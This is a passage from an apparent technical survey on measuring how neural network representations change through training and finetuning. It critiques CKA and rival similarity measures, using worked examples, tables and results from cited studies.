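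Shuffling the examples can't provide a baseline for neuron-space overlap, which doesn't depend on their order. It is also little help in comparing two checkpoints of one run, because they are already known to be related and a CKA of 0.998 will exceed almost any shuffled score. A more useful baseline would show whether the 0.002 gap from 1 is larger than sampling, or an uninteresting difference between runs, would produce.

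### Measuring a noise floor

The easiest precaution is to use the same examples at every checkpoint. Suppose CKA with the pretrained model is 0.990 at one checkpoint and 0.987 at a later one, and each score has a standard error of 0.003. If the scores came from separate probe sets, the difference of 0.003 would have a standard error of 0.0042 and could easily be due to chance. With shared examples, a probe set that raises one score tends to raise the other. If the correlation between their errors is 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.003 × √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0009, so the drop is more than three standard errors.

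Researchers can estimate the standard error of the difference between two scores by resampling the probe set, computing both scores on each resample, and taking the standard deviation of their difference. Comparing a separate error bar for each score would ignore the correlation that comes from using the same examples for both. With text, the resampling should draw whole texts.

The usual *bootstrap*, which draws n examples with replacement, reintroduces the bias that debiased CKA is meant to remove. Some examples are drawn more than once, so their similarities to themselves also appear off the diagonal. On average there are n − 1 such entries, almost as many as the n diagonal entries the estimator removes. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids this. For example, a researcher could split 10,000 examples into ten sets of 1,000, compute the difference on each, and divide the standard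 deviation of the ten results by √10 to estimate the error for the full set.

Resampling inputs does not test whether another training run would produce the same change. Kwok and colleagues made training fully deterministic, so that two copies trained with the same data order ended up identical and any distance between them had to come from a deliberate change. Changing even a single weight early in training made the copies diverge, while later changes had much less effect. Enlarging the probe set would not remove this divergence.

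A claim about the effect of a dataset or training method therefore needs repeated runs that change the seed and data order and keep everything else fixed. If two runs on the same data differ in CKA by 0.001 at a given step, a difference of 0.001 between two datasets at that step means little, however precise the measurement. Error bars computed over layers can't replace these repeats. Altaf computed intervals by resampling whole layers, but notes that they describe the spread within one run, so he trained second copies to estimate the variation between runs.

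## Following a network through training from scratch

To follow a layer through training, a researcher must choose what to compare each checkpoint with. The usual choices are the final checkpoint, the first, the previous one, or the checkpoint at the same step of another run. This choice matters because a layer that looks settled when compared with one of these can look far from settled when compared with another.

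### Choosing the reference checkpoint

In another example with the same four inputs, a layer's only signal before training is u₁. From checkpoint 1 on, a second neuron carries an equally strong signal, which starts as u₂ and rotates by 10° per checkpoint until it reaches u₃ at checkpoint 10. If the second signals at two trained checkpoints are an angle θ apart, the CKA between those checkpoints is (1 + cos²θ)/2.

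| Checkpoint | CKA with the first | CKA with the previous | CKA with the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1 | – | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1 |

When measured by CKA with the first checkpoint, the layer appears to stop changing after checkpoint 1, because the second signal stays at right angles to u₁ wherever it turns. CKA with the previous checkpoint shows slow change, but it doesn't show that the small steps together completely replace u₂. It also depends on how often the researcher saves checkpoints, and saving only every second one would lower it to 0.94.

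CKA with the final checkpoint reveals the turn. However, it always equals 1 at the final checkpoint, wherever training stops, so it can't show that the layer has converged. It also makes the untrained layer look closer to the final state than checkpoint 1.

In *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder alongside an image generator and used CKA to compare the encoder's checkpoints with the first checkpoint and with neighboring ones. The encoder initially returned every image unchanged, so CKA with the first checkpoint measures how close its output remains to raw pixels. It fell to 0.46 by step 50,000. From step 30,000 on, CKA between neighboring checkpoints was above 0.95, which Zhang and colleagues describe as stabilizing.

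CKA scores of 0.46 and 0.95 correspond to angles of 63° and 18°. Two steps of 18° in the same direction would lower the CKA between the start and end to 0.80, so scores just above 0.95 would still allow considerable movement. The encoder's task also kept changing, because it learned to tell real images from generated ones while the generator improved.

In a map of the similarity between every pair of checkpoints, one edge shows similarity to the first checkpoint, the opposite edge shows similarity to the last, and the cells beside the diagonal show similarity between neighboring checkpoints. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, computed CKA maps for individual layers of image classifiers, mostly over 4,000 epochs. The maps contain blocks of epochs with similar representations, separated by periods of faster change.

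Sharon and Dar link these blocks to three phases: learning general patterns, memorizing unusual or mislabeled images, and further change after the network fits its training data perfectly. They placed the boundary between the first two phases by hand, partly by looking at the CKA maps, so its agreement with the blocks is weak evidence for the link. They defined the start of the third phase independently, as the point where training error falls below 0.001.

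### Whether lower layers settle first

The best-known early finding about training, from the SVCCA paper, is that layers near the input settle first. Raghu and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network and a residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10, except in the very top layers.

In the early-freezing experiment, layer i of the convolutional network's L layers stopped training after a fraction i/L of the total time. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. The lower layers evidently didn't need the full training time, although the higher layers may have adapted to whatever state the lower ones had reached.

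A comparison with the final checkpoint alone can't distinguish a layer that learned quickly from one that barely changed. In a 10-layer image classifier that Kornblith and colleagues studied, CKA between the first layers of trained and untrained networks was slightly above 0.8. A plot of that layer's similarity to its final state would start above 0.8 and seem to converge almost at once. Comparing the layer with the first checkpoint as well would show that it had changed little.

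The order also depends on the architecture. Sharon and Dar found that the layers of a vision transformer (a Transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches) changed in step, while those of ResNet-18, a residual convolutional network, did not. They attribute the vision transformer's behavior to the connections that carry each layer's input forward to its output.

When ResNet-18 was trained with Adam, its first layer moved away from its random initialization and later moved back towards it. After the network fitted its training data perfectly, this layer was more similar to an untrained one than to its own state at the epochs with the lowest test error before that point. It also resembled random initializations other than its own.

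The return did not occur with plain gradient descent, in narrower networks or in the vision transformer. It also disappeared when Sharon and Dar raised a small constant in Adam's formula from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01, which in effect switched off Adam's separate step size for each weight.

CKA for this first layer was high throughout, so the layer appeared to change little. Sharon and Dar therefore also trained a new linear probe on the layer at each checkpoint and counted how often the probes from two checkpoints predicted the same class. The test points came from 500 planes, each passing through three training images.

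The probe scores varied more than CKA did, and they showed only a temporary return towards the random state. CKA may therefore have understated changes that mattered for classification. The wider range is not conclusive, however, because the two scores have different scales and training the probes adds some randomness.

### Comparing two runs

Comparing two runs shows whether they arrive at the same representation. Using PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on true labels ended up more alike than networks that memorized shuffled labels. They also found that wide networks converged to more similar solutions than narrow networks, and that networks with the same architecture formed separate clusters according to their learning rate.

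The finding about width depends more on the measure. With a fixed probe set, CCA scores between unrelated layers rise as the layers get wider, so some of the extra similarity could be due to chance. Shuffling the examples at each width would show how much.

The learning-rate clusters raise a different problem for comparing runs during training, since two runs at step 10,000 may have reached quite different stages if one learns faster. Comparing them at equal loss as well as at equal steps would help to distinguish a delay in learning from a lasting difference.

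Even runs with identical settings can diverge, as the earlier example of two copies differing in a single weight showed. Kwok and colleagues did most of these experiments on a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, changing one copy's weights at a chosen step. They compared the finished networks using several measures, including angular CKA at the last residual block and the *loss barrier*, the largest rise in loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights.

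Adding noise at a ten-thousandth of the scale of the initial weights before training caused large barriers. Adding it after 0.5% of training had much less effect. Halfway through training, only noise at about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights produced a barrier.

Angular CKA was also larger for earlier and larger changes. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, so the divergence is probably not just a different ordering of the same neurons. Averaging the two networks' outputs gave higher accuracy when their representations were further apart, as measured by CKA. Pairs with no barrier still had a nonzero angle between them, so CKA detected differences that the barrier didn't.

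Kwok and colleagues computed angular CKA only after training, so their measurements don't show when the representations separated. They did track the loss barrier and the distance between the weights during training. Both grew, but not at the exponential rate that a simple model of chaos would predict.

Sensitivity early in training is a serious source of noise when comparing two datasets or optimizers. Changing a single weight by an amount well below the numerical noise of ordinary hardware was enough to cause divergence, so two runs with the same seed may still separate. If the question concerns later training, starting both runs from one checkpoint saved after the sensitive period would reduce the noise in the comparison.

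### Tracking individual features

CKA reduces a whole layer to one number, so it can't show which features changed. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) compared CKA with a method that follows features one at a time. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. As an example, they computed linear CKA between layer 8 after the first epoch and every layer over 120 epochs. The resulting map showed a general trend in similarity.

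To find features, Järve and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. They trained one for each sampled combination of epoch and layer, and looked for a given feature elsewhere in two ways:

- They applied the original autoencoder to the other layer or epoch and checked whether the feature responded to the same images.
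- They searched the other location's own autoencoder for the feature whose responses matched best.

They kept the higher of the two methods' correlations. The first method can miss the feature if the activations rotate, even when they still contain the information. The second can still find the feature if the new autoencoder has learned it.

Among features from the same layer and epoch, some moved to earlier layers, some stayed where they were and others spread over many layers. Across starting points, at most 4% of features moved to deeper layers. Movement to earlier layers was more common, especially early in training, and averaged about 2.5 layers where it was strongest. Features also became more specialized. In one sample, 8% of features from epoch 1 responded mainly to a single image class, compared with 33% of those from epoch 300.

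A fall in CKA at layer 8 could mean that a feature moved to layer 6, that it vanished, or that a new feature appeared beside it. Any of these changes could also happen without noticeably affecting the score if the feature involved has little variance.

Järve and colleagues also report that deeper layers stabilize earlier and more strongly than shallow ones, which seems to contradict the SVCCA finding. But they define a stable feature as one that stays at about the same depth, while Raghu and colleagues measured how close a whole layer was to its final state. The studies also used different architectures, so both results could be right.

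Feature tracking has its own sources of error. Autoencoders can find different features when retrained, so when a feature seems to vanish, the new autoencoder may only have missed it. Choosing the best match from up to 960 candidates also produces some correlation by chance. Järve and colleagues say that stronger claims would need several seeds. CKA needs no extra training and is easier to reproduce, so it is a reasonable way to find layers and epochs to examine more closely.

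### Rotation within a fixed subspace

Representations can keep changing after a network has learned its task. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studies a simple case in which the change is a rotation. A one-layer network, y = Wx, maps 50 inputs to 30 outputs. It learns by Oja's rule, which trains its outputs to represent the top principal components of the input data. Any rotation of the outputs is an equally good solution.

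For each input x, with learning rate η, the rule changes the weights by

ΔW = ηy(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ.

Split x into x∥, the part inside the principal subspace, and x⊥, the part outside it that the network has learned to ignore. Once the network has converged, y = Wx∥ and Wᵀy = x∥, so the bracket equals x⊥ and

ΔW = η(Wx∥)x⊥ᵀ.

The update is zero only if one of the two parts is zero, so inputs with both parts keep disturbing the weights even though there is nothing left to learn. These disturbances tilt the subspace slightly, and later updates correct the tilt. This process also rotates the outputs slightly, and these rotations accumulate because every rotation is equally good and so nothing corrects them.

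In simulations, the weights continued to span the right subspace, as measured by Grassmann distance, and the average size of the outputs stayed the same. Meanwhile, the cosine similarity between each stimulus's current and earlier representations fell steadily.

When the ignored directions have a small variance λ, the drift rate is proportional to η³λ², where η is the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate therefore makes drift eight times as fast, and drift should nearly stop if the learning rate falls to zero at the end of training. Pashakhanloo derives the same dependence for a linear autoencoder trained by gradient descent.

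To see which measures detect a rotation, suppose that all of a 768-neuron layer's variance lies in one plane, with more variance along one axis than the other. Suppose also that the activations rotate within that plane between two checkpoints.

| Measure | 30° rotation | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron-space overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron-space overlap, k = 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
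| Cosine similarity of each example's activations | 0.87 | 0 |

CKA and CCA do not detect the rotation. Neuron-space overlap detects it only if the cutoff k keeps one axis of the rotation plane and drops the other. Comparing each example's activations directly always detects the rotation, but it also responds to every other kind of change.

Even a small rotation can make a probe trained at an earlier checkpoint misclassify inputs. Suppose four inputs lie at (±5, ±0.5) in the plane, as in X. A probe that reads the strong axis still classifies all four correctly after a 30° rotation. A probe that reads the weak axis gets two of them wrong once the rotation exceeds 5.7°, because the strong signal then contributes more to its reading than the weak signal does. At that angle, CKA is still exactly 1 and the top-1 overlap is 0.99.

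It is less certain how much of this drift happens in ordinary networks. A linear network can rotate its hidden layer freely because the next layer can undo the rotation. Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The next layer can still undo a reordering of the neurons, but generally not a rotation, so these networks have less freedom to drift. Pashakhanloo also found that ignored inputs contribute to drift in a small nonlinear network, though drift is not always a pure rotation.

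Researchers can check whether a representation has rotated between two checkpoints by computing the Procrustes distance twice, once with the best rotation and once with none. If the distance is large without rotation and small with it, most of the change is rotation.

### Training as a path of subspaces

Several papers from 2026 treat a sequence of representations as a path through the space of all k-dimensional subspaces. In most cases, the path runs through a network's layers instead of through training. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) measures the path's speed by the Grassmann distance between adjacent layers and computes its curvature from three consecutive layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly tracks the directions most relevant to predicting the next token. The same formulas would work for studying how one layer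 changes across successive training checkpoints, but these results only describe how a network processes an input.

*OASIS* (2026) measures subspaces during training, with a score that runs from 0 for identical subspaces to 1 for orthogonal ones. It aims to save memory by learning a low-dimensional subspace for the activations. Updating the subspace continuously gave a lower training loss than recomputing its principal components at intervals. The paper attributes the difference largely to noise in the batches used for recomputing, so the lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the subspace moves quickly.

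In *Nexusformer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) enlarged a language model with 240 million parameters and continued training it, so its path doesn't start from scratch. They report that the path first moves away from its starting point and then returns. They measure this movement with a radius computed from changes in the distribution of weight values, and fit a line relating the radius to perplexity.

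Their control experiment weakens the link between the return and performance. When the added weights started at zero, the run ended with a radius of 0.12 and a loss of 2.334, compared with a radius above 0.95 and a slightly lower loss of about 2.32 when they started with noise. The return was therefore not necessary for a good result. The distribution of weight values also doesn't determine which directions the activations span.

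A further problem for any path of subspaces is that noise inflates its measured length. Suppose a subspace turns steadily by 0.3° between checkpoints, and random movement in other directions adds 1° to each step. Each step then measures about 1.04°, so the path through 100 steps is 104° long, although its ends are only about 32° apart. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint would shorten the measured path to about 44° without any change in training. Noise also inflates measured curvature, because random steps make a nearly straight path look jagged.

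Plotting distance against the number of steps between checkpoints is more informative than path length alone. Steady movement in one direction makes the distance grow in proportion to the number of steps, while a random walk makes it grow with the square root of that number.

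## Following a model through finetuning

Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights, so CKA between the pretrained and finetuned models begins at exactly 1 and often stays above 0.99. Researchers then have to interpret differences in the third or fourth decimal place.

### Why scores crowd near 1

Let u and v be the two models' centered Gram matrices, each written as one long vector and divided by its length. CKA is u · v, and ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u · v, so

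1 − CKA = ½‖u − v‖².

The gap from 1 therefore grows with the square of the change, and halving the change leaves a quarter of the gap.

| Change, ‖u − v‖ | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.063 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 |

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the change in the Gram matrix and the CKA score for models derived from Llama-2-7B, an open language model. One of them, Llemma-7B, is a mathematics model trained on a further 700 billion tokens. The two models' Gram matrices differed by 17.7% of the original's length, but CKA was 0.986. Half the square of 0.177 is 0.0157, close to the actual gap of 0.0144 between CKA and 1. The two figures differ slightly because the 17.7% includes a change in overall scale, which CKA ignores.

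CKA is less sensitive to changes in weak directions because their size is squared twice. In the four-input example, neuron 2's activations are a tenth the size of neuron 1's. The Gram matrix contains products of activations, so replacing neuron 2's signal changes it by only 1.4%, and squaring that change gives a gap of 0.0001 between CKA and 1. If neuron 2 stayed the same and neuron 1's signal turned by 8.1° towards u₃, the activations would move by the same total amount, 14% of their length, but CKA would fall to 0.98, a gap about 200 times as large.

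Angular CKA spreads these scores out but also magnifies their sampling error. Suppose two checkpoints have CKA scores of 0.998 and 0.997 with the pretrained model, and the difference has a standard error of 0.0005. The difference is twice its standard error. As angles, the scores are 3.62° and 4.44°, so the difference is 0.82° and its standard error is about 0.41°, which is still a ratio of two.

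### Crowded scores can still be in order

Zhang and colleagues designed their comparison to keep scores high after finetuning so that they could still recognize copied models. They used 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as whether parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each attention head (a part of the model that determines which earlier tokens to draw on), they subtracted one prompt's attention pattern from the other's and kept the three largest singular values of the difference. They computed linear CKA on these values, not on ordinary activations.

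The table also includes REEF, an earlier method that applies CKA to hidden states.

| Model derived from Llama-2-7B | Tokens of further training | CKA on attention differences | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9989 | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9986 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9985 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9963 | 0.9974 |
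| CodeLLaMA-7B | 500 billion | 0.9890 | 0.9947 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.9856 | 0.9962 |

CKA on attention differences falls steadily as the amount of training rises, although all six scores lie within 0.014 of one another. A narrow range therefore doesn't by itself prevent scores from following the amount of training. The REEF scores are just as close together but don't follow it. For example, the model with 5 million extra tokens scores lower than the one with 700 billion. This doesn't prove that the REEF order is wrong, because token counts are only a rough guide to how much a model changed.

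The choice of input to CKA can affect the score far more than crowding does. When Zhang and colleagues used the attention patterns themselves, without subtracting, the score for Llemma-7B fell from 0.986 to 0.29, while the score for WizardMath-7B stayed at 0.99.

### The complaint about noise

No identifiable experiment supports the complaint that CKA is too noisy to follow finetuning, so there is no model, probe set, estimator or checkpoint spacing to check. In the nearest documented criticism, which concerns training from scratch, Järve and colleagues wrote that CKA "lacks the resolution" to show how individual features evolve. This is a different problem from noise, and a larger probe set wouldn't fix it.

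*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) provides some evidence on noise from 240 finetuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa used 290 probe inputs to compare each model before and after finetuning at seven depths, then fitted a line to the amount of change across those depths for each run. A positive slope means that layers nearer the output changed more.

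The main probe set consisted of inputs about mathematics and relations. Billa also repeated the analysis for BERT base with 290 Wikipedia sentences, and separately repeated the training with three seeds. These are slopes based on Procrustes distance:

| Finetuning objective | Main probe set | Wikipedia probe set | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict masked words | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
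| Predict masked spans | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.008 |
| SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.500 | 0.016 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.639 | 0.641 | 0.056 |

SimCSE and Barlow Twins train a model to give similar representations to two versions of the same input. For the first three objectives, changing the probe set shifted the slope more than changing the seed typically did, but the order of the objectives stayed the same. Much of this shift may come from the kind of input, since finetuning can affect mathematics and Wikipedia text differently. If so, adding more inputs of the same kind wouldn't remove the shift.

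CKA and Procrustes slopes had the same sign in all 226 runs where Billa computed both. Under standard training, 189 of 190 slopes were positive, so the matching signs are weak evidence that the measures are equally good. But the signs also matched in a control experiment where seven of 20 slopes were zero or negative. Even so, agreement on where change is largest doesn't show that CKA can order checkpoints a few hundred steps apart.

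Billa also used CKA to compare the gradients that different training objectives produce at a model's last layer. It returned exactly 0.0 for every pair of objectives, which Billa attributes to unrelated gradient patterns. But ordinary CKA between unrelated data is slightly above zero, and would be about 0.05 for 16,000 samples spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Rounding or a numerical problem may therefore have contributed. This failure is only weak evidence about the reliability of CKA on activations, which gave sensible results in the same study.

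### Where finetuning changes the network

Other CKA studies also find that later layers change most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared individual tokens' activations before and after finetuning in four language models. In every model and task, the largest changes were in the later layers.

One explanation is that later layers are closer to the loss and receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling every layer's update to 0.1% of the size of its weights at each step. In BERT base, OPT-125m and GPT-2 medium, the slope stayed positive for 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective. In Pythia-160m and CodeGen-350M, which run attention and the feed-forward sublayer in parallel, the slope stayed positive for only three of eight, and one of those three was barely above zero. The size of the updates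 therefore explains only part of the pattern. The difference between the two designs narrowed in larger models.

How concentrated the change looks depends on the scale. Billa reports each depth's share of the total 1 − CKA, which squares the changes and so exaggerates the largest one. If one layer changes by 10% and another by 1%, the first accounts for 91% of the change but 99% of the total gap. Taking square roots of Billa's average shares roughly undoes this:

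| Model | Final layer's share of 1 − CKA | Share after taking square roots |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 41% | 28% |
| Pythia-160m | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98% | 76% |

The change in GPT-2 is still the most concentrated, but the layers before the last no longer look almost untouched.

The effect of finetuning on CKA also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) finetuned models at several ranks, where a higher rank allows a broader change to the weights. On two paraphrase tasks, which test whether two sentences or questions have the same meaning, CKA in the final layer stayed high even at the larger ranks. On sentiment and grammaticality tasks, CKA fell as the rank rose, especially in the upper layers. *SliceFine* interprets the high scores to mean that the paraphrase tasks needed only modest adjustments. That is plausible, but a high score could also come from a larger change in low-variance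 directions.

### A stability measure as a rival to CKA

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) makes the most direct case against using CKA for finetuning and proposes a rival measure called Shesha. The default version splits a layer's neurons into two groups, uses each group separately to compute the distances between all pairs of inputs, and then computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A high score means that inputs that are close together in one group's activations tend to be close together in the other's.

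This score describes a single model, so two equally stable models can still represent the inputs quite differently. Shesha's software documentation, *Drift Metrics*, therefore includes a separate score, called drift, for comparing a model before and after finetuning. Drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two models' distances.

Raju compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on four types of prompt. On average, Shesha changed by 25.1%, Procrustes by 15.0% and CKA by 12.8%. Raju concludes that Shesha is nearly twice as sensitive as CKA. The gap was widest for the Llama models, where Shesha changed by 34.0% and CKA by 6.5%.

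But a larger percentage doesn't by itself mean a more sensitive measure. A 12.8% drop from 1 leaves a CKA of 0.872, which corresponds to an angle of 29°, or 33% of the way to 90°. Reporting the angle would make CKA look more sensitive than Shesha without adding any information. The comparison also measured only the size of the changes, not how well they tracked changes in the models' behavior.

Raju's other experiments did include a measure of behavior. In one, he added increasing amounts of noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and measured their accuracy on sentiment classification. The correlation with lost accuracy was 0.937 for CKA, 0.935 for Procrustes and 0.927 for Shesha. With the warning threshold set at a 5% change for every measure, Shesha crossed it before CKA in 19 models and at the same time in the other seven. However, a 5% change in one measure isn't equivalent to a 5% change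 in another.

A fairer test uses every possible threshold and summarizes the results in a score called AUC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. Raju ran this test on changes made with LoRA, a finetuning method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. Shesha scored 0.990, Procrustes 0.988 and CKA 0.987, so most of Shesha's apparent advantage disappears in this test.

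Procrustes raised false alarms in 44% of cases where accuracy fell by less than 1%, compared with 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. Raju attributes this to small perturbations adding up across many weak directions, which Procrustes weights more heavily than CKA does. Scale may also contribute, because Procrustes distance grows in proportion to a small change, whereas 1 − CKA grows with its square, so a fixed threshold would be much stricter for Procrustes. With thresholds set to give 5% false alarms, Procrustes still detected 85.4% of the LoRA changes, compared with 90.2% for Shesha.

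The drift score can detect changes in weak directions that barely affect CKA. Between X and Y in the four-input example, the rank correlation of the distances is only 0.5, while CKA is 0.9999. Ranking gives the difference between 10 and 10.05 the same weight as the difference between 1 and 10. But the rank correlation would still be 0.5 if neuron 2 were a thousand times weaker, so noise can have a large effect when many distances are nearly equal.

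### Predicting what finetuning will erase

CKA works well in some finetuning studies. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) studied CLIP, a model that can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on by matching them with text. Finetuning on one task can damage this zero-shot ability. Xia finetuned CLIP 48 times, covering every combination of two datasets (satellite images and pet breeds), two methods (full finetuning and LoRA), four learning rates and three seeds.

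For each run, Xia computed CKA with the original model on 200 or 222 unlabeled images from the new task and averaged it over the 12 blocks. He then measured how much of its original zero-shot accuracy the model retained on CIFAR-100, a different set of images. These are the results for the learning rates with the best validation accuracy:

| New task | Method | CKA | Zero-shot accuracy retained |
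|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full finetuning | 0.802 | 41.2% |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 0.900 | 86.4% |
| Pet breeds | Full finetuning | 0.676 | 21.8% |
| Pet breeds | LoRA | 0.935 | 97.7% |

Across the 48 runs, the rank correlation between CKA and final retention was 0.960. It was 0.959 when CKA was measured after the first of six epochs. Xia then repeated the experiment on textures and traffic signs, which he had kept out of the original analysis. The correlations were 0.952 with CKA measured at the end of finetuning and 0.938 with CKA measured after the first epoch.

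So a small probe set doesn't necessarily make CKA too noisy to be useful in finetuning. But the task was relatively easy, because the learning rates differed by a factor of up to 33 and produced large differences in CKA. The ranking of the runs by CKA hardly changed after the first epoch, by which time the typical run had made 40% of its total weight change. The early score therefore mostly reflected which runs had already moved furthest. Xia did not test whether small changes in CKA during a single run predict changes in retention.

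Retention also correlated strongly with two simpler measures. The correlation was −0.919 for the average cosine distance between the original and finetuned models' output vectors for the same image, and −0.84 for relative weight change. With only 16 combinations of task, method and learning rate, Xia could not show that CKA was better than either. Among satellite-image runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, choosing by CKA gave a run that retained 50.1% of zero-shot accuracy, and choosing by cosine distance gave one that retained 56.9%. A random choice would average 41.2%.

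*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised finetuning of a language model on example answers with finetuning by reinforcement learning. Models that reached similar accuracy on the new task differed greatly in how much they had forgotten. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised finetuning.

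These scores use CKNNA, a variant of CKA that includes only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbors in both models, although a figure in the paper labels them as CKA. The 0.94 is therefore not directly comparable with *PRISM*'s scores above 0.998, which also come from reinforcement learning. Still, both studies suggest that reinforcement learning can leave most of a representation in place, so a CKA close to 1 may partly reflect a change that really is small.

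Shenfeld and colleagues also tested what predicts forgetting in a small image classifier, with about 500 runs for each of five training methods. The change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Simple distances between activations explained only 52% to 55%, partly because the relationship between distance and forgetting differed between supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. This is a reason to check whether Xia's finding holds across different kinds of training, although the distances tested here were not CKA.

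### Subspace measures during finetuning

Neuron-space overlap is a natural alternative to CKA because finetuning keeps the neurons in the same order. But the literature seems to lack a direct comparison of the two on the same finetuning checkpoints. Prasanth K uses linear CKA and principal angles to study a LoRA-finetuned model, but the angles compare learned dictionaries of directions, so they don't show which measure follows the activations better.

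Zhang and colleagues replaced CKA with CCA and SVCCA on the same attention data. The average similarity between unrelated models was 0.16 for CKA, 0.24 for SVCCA and 0.31 for CCA. This favors CKA for telling model families apart, which is a different task from ordering checkpoints. The CCA result must depend on some truncation or regularization, because Llama-2-7B has over 3,000 columns in this comparison but only 60 rows, so plain CCA between it and any similarly wide model would be 1.

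Other studies apply subspace measures to weight matrices, and these scores can also cluster near 1, as Ge and colleagues' scores did. Projection overlap uses squared cosines, which barely change at small angles, so the overlap would still be 99.5% if every direction tilted by 4°.

Listing the principal angles keeps detail that a single similarity score loses. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) uses such a list to measure how far the main singular directions of weight matrices rotate. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same method as fine-grained but says that it keeps all the singular vectors. The singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space both before and after finetuning, so every principal angle should be zero unless the method uses a smaller set of directions.

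### Finding out why a score hardly moves

To check for sampling error, a researcher can split the probe set into subsets. If the difference between two checkpoints keeps changing sign between subsets, the probe set is too small for this comparison, and more inputs and debiased CKA would help. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) uses debiased CKA in minibatches to compare a pretrained medical-image model with three finetuned versions.

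If the difference is small but has the same sign on every set, noise doesn't explain it. The next check is to remove the pretrained model's largest principal components from both models' representations and recompute CKA. In the four-input example, removing neuron 1 lowers the score from 0.9999 to 0. A drop like this means the change is in low-variance directions. If the score stays close to 1, the arrangement of the inputs along the remaining directions has also changed little.

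Rotating the activations leaves CKA at 1, with or without the largest components, so detecting rotation requires another measure. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) pairs CKA with the cosine similarity between each input's activations in the two models. If cosine similarity falls while CKA stays near 1, the activations have probably rotated.

Applying these distinctions to the documented cases gives the following diagnoses, some of them tentative:

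| Observation | Most likely cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| *PRISM*: CKA above 0.998 after reinforcement learning | A small change on a compressed scale, possibly also weak directions | A control run, and CKA without the largest components |
| BERT copies finetuned from different seeds: CKA tracks accuracy on misleading sentences poorly in late layers | Weak directions | PWCCA or mean CCA, which tracked it better |
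| Järve and colleagues: CKA shows only a general trend | One number for a whole layer | Tracking individual features |
| Raju: Shesha changes twice as much as CKA | Mostly different scales | Thresholds calibrated for each measure |
| Billa: nearly all of GPT-2's change is in the last layer | Partly the squaring in 1 − CKA | Angles or square roots |

Sampling error isn't the main explanation for any of these cases, though it could still be a problem when checkpoints are close together.

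A subspace measure helps only if it responds to the kind of change that occurred. In the four-input example, only CCA detected a weak neuron's new responses, and only neuron-space overlap detected that two neurons had swapped signals.

A large fall in CKA can also be misleading. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows by derivation that when one of two otherwise identical representations gains strong, irrelevant noise across many neurons, CKA falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of examples. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, this limit is about 0.1, even though the original signal is still present.

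Because the neurons correspond, a researcher can also subtract the pretrained activations from the finetuned ones and study the difference. For X and Y, the difference is zero for neuron 1 and u₃ − u₂ for neuron 2, so the change is obvious even though neuron 2 is weak. Principal components of the difference show which directions changed most, regardless of how much variance they had before. The difference also includes changes that don't affect what the model can do. Comparing it with the difference from a control run, such as one with shuffled labels, would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of further training in general.
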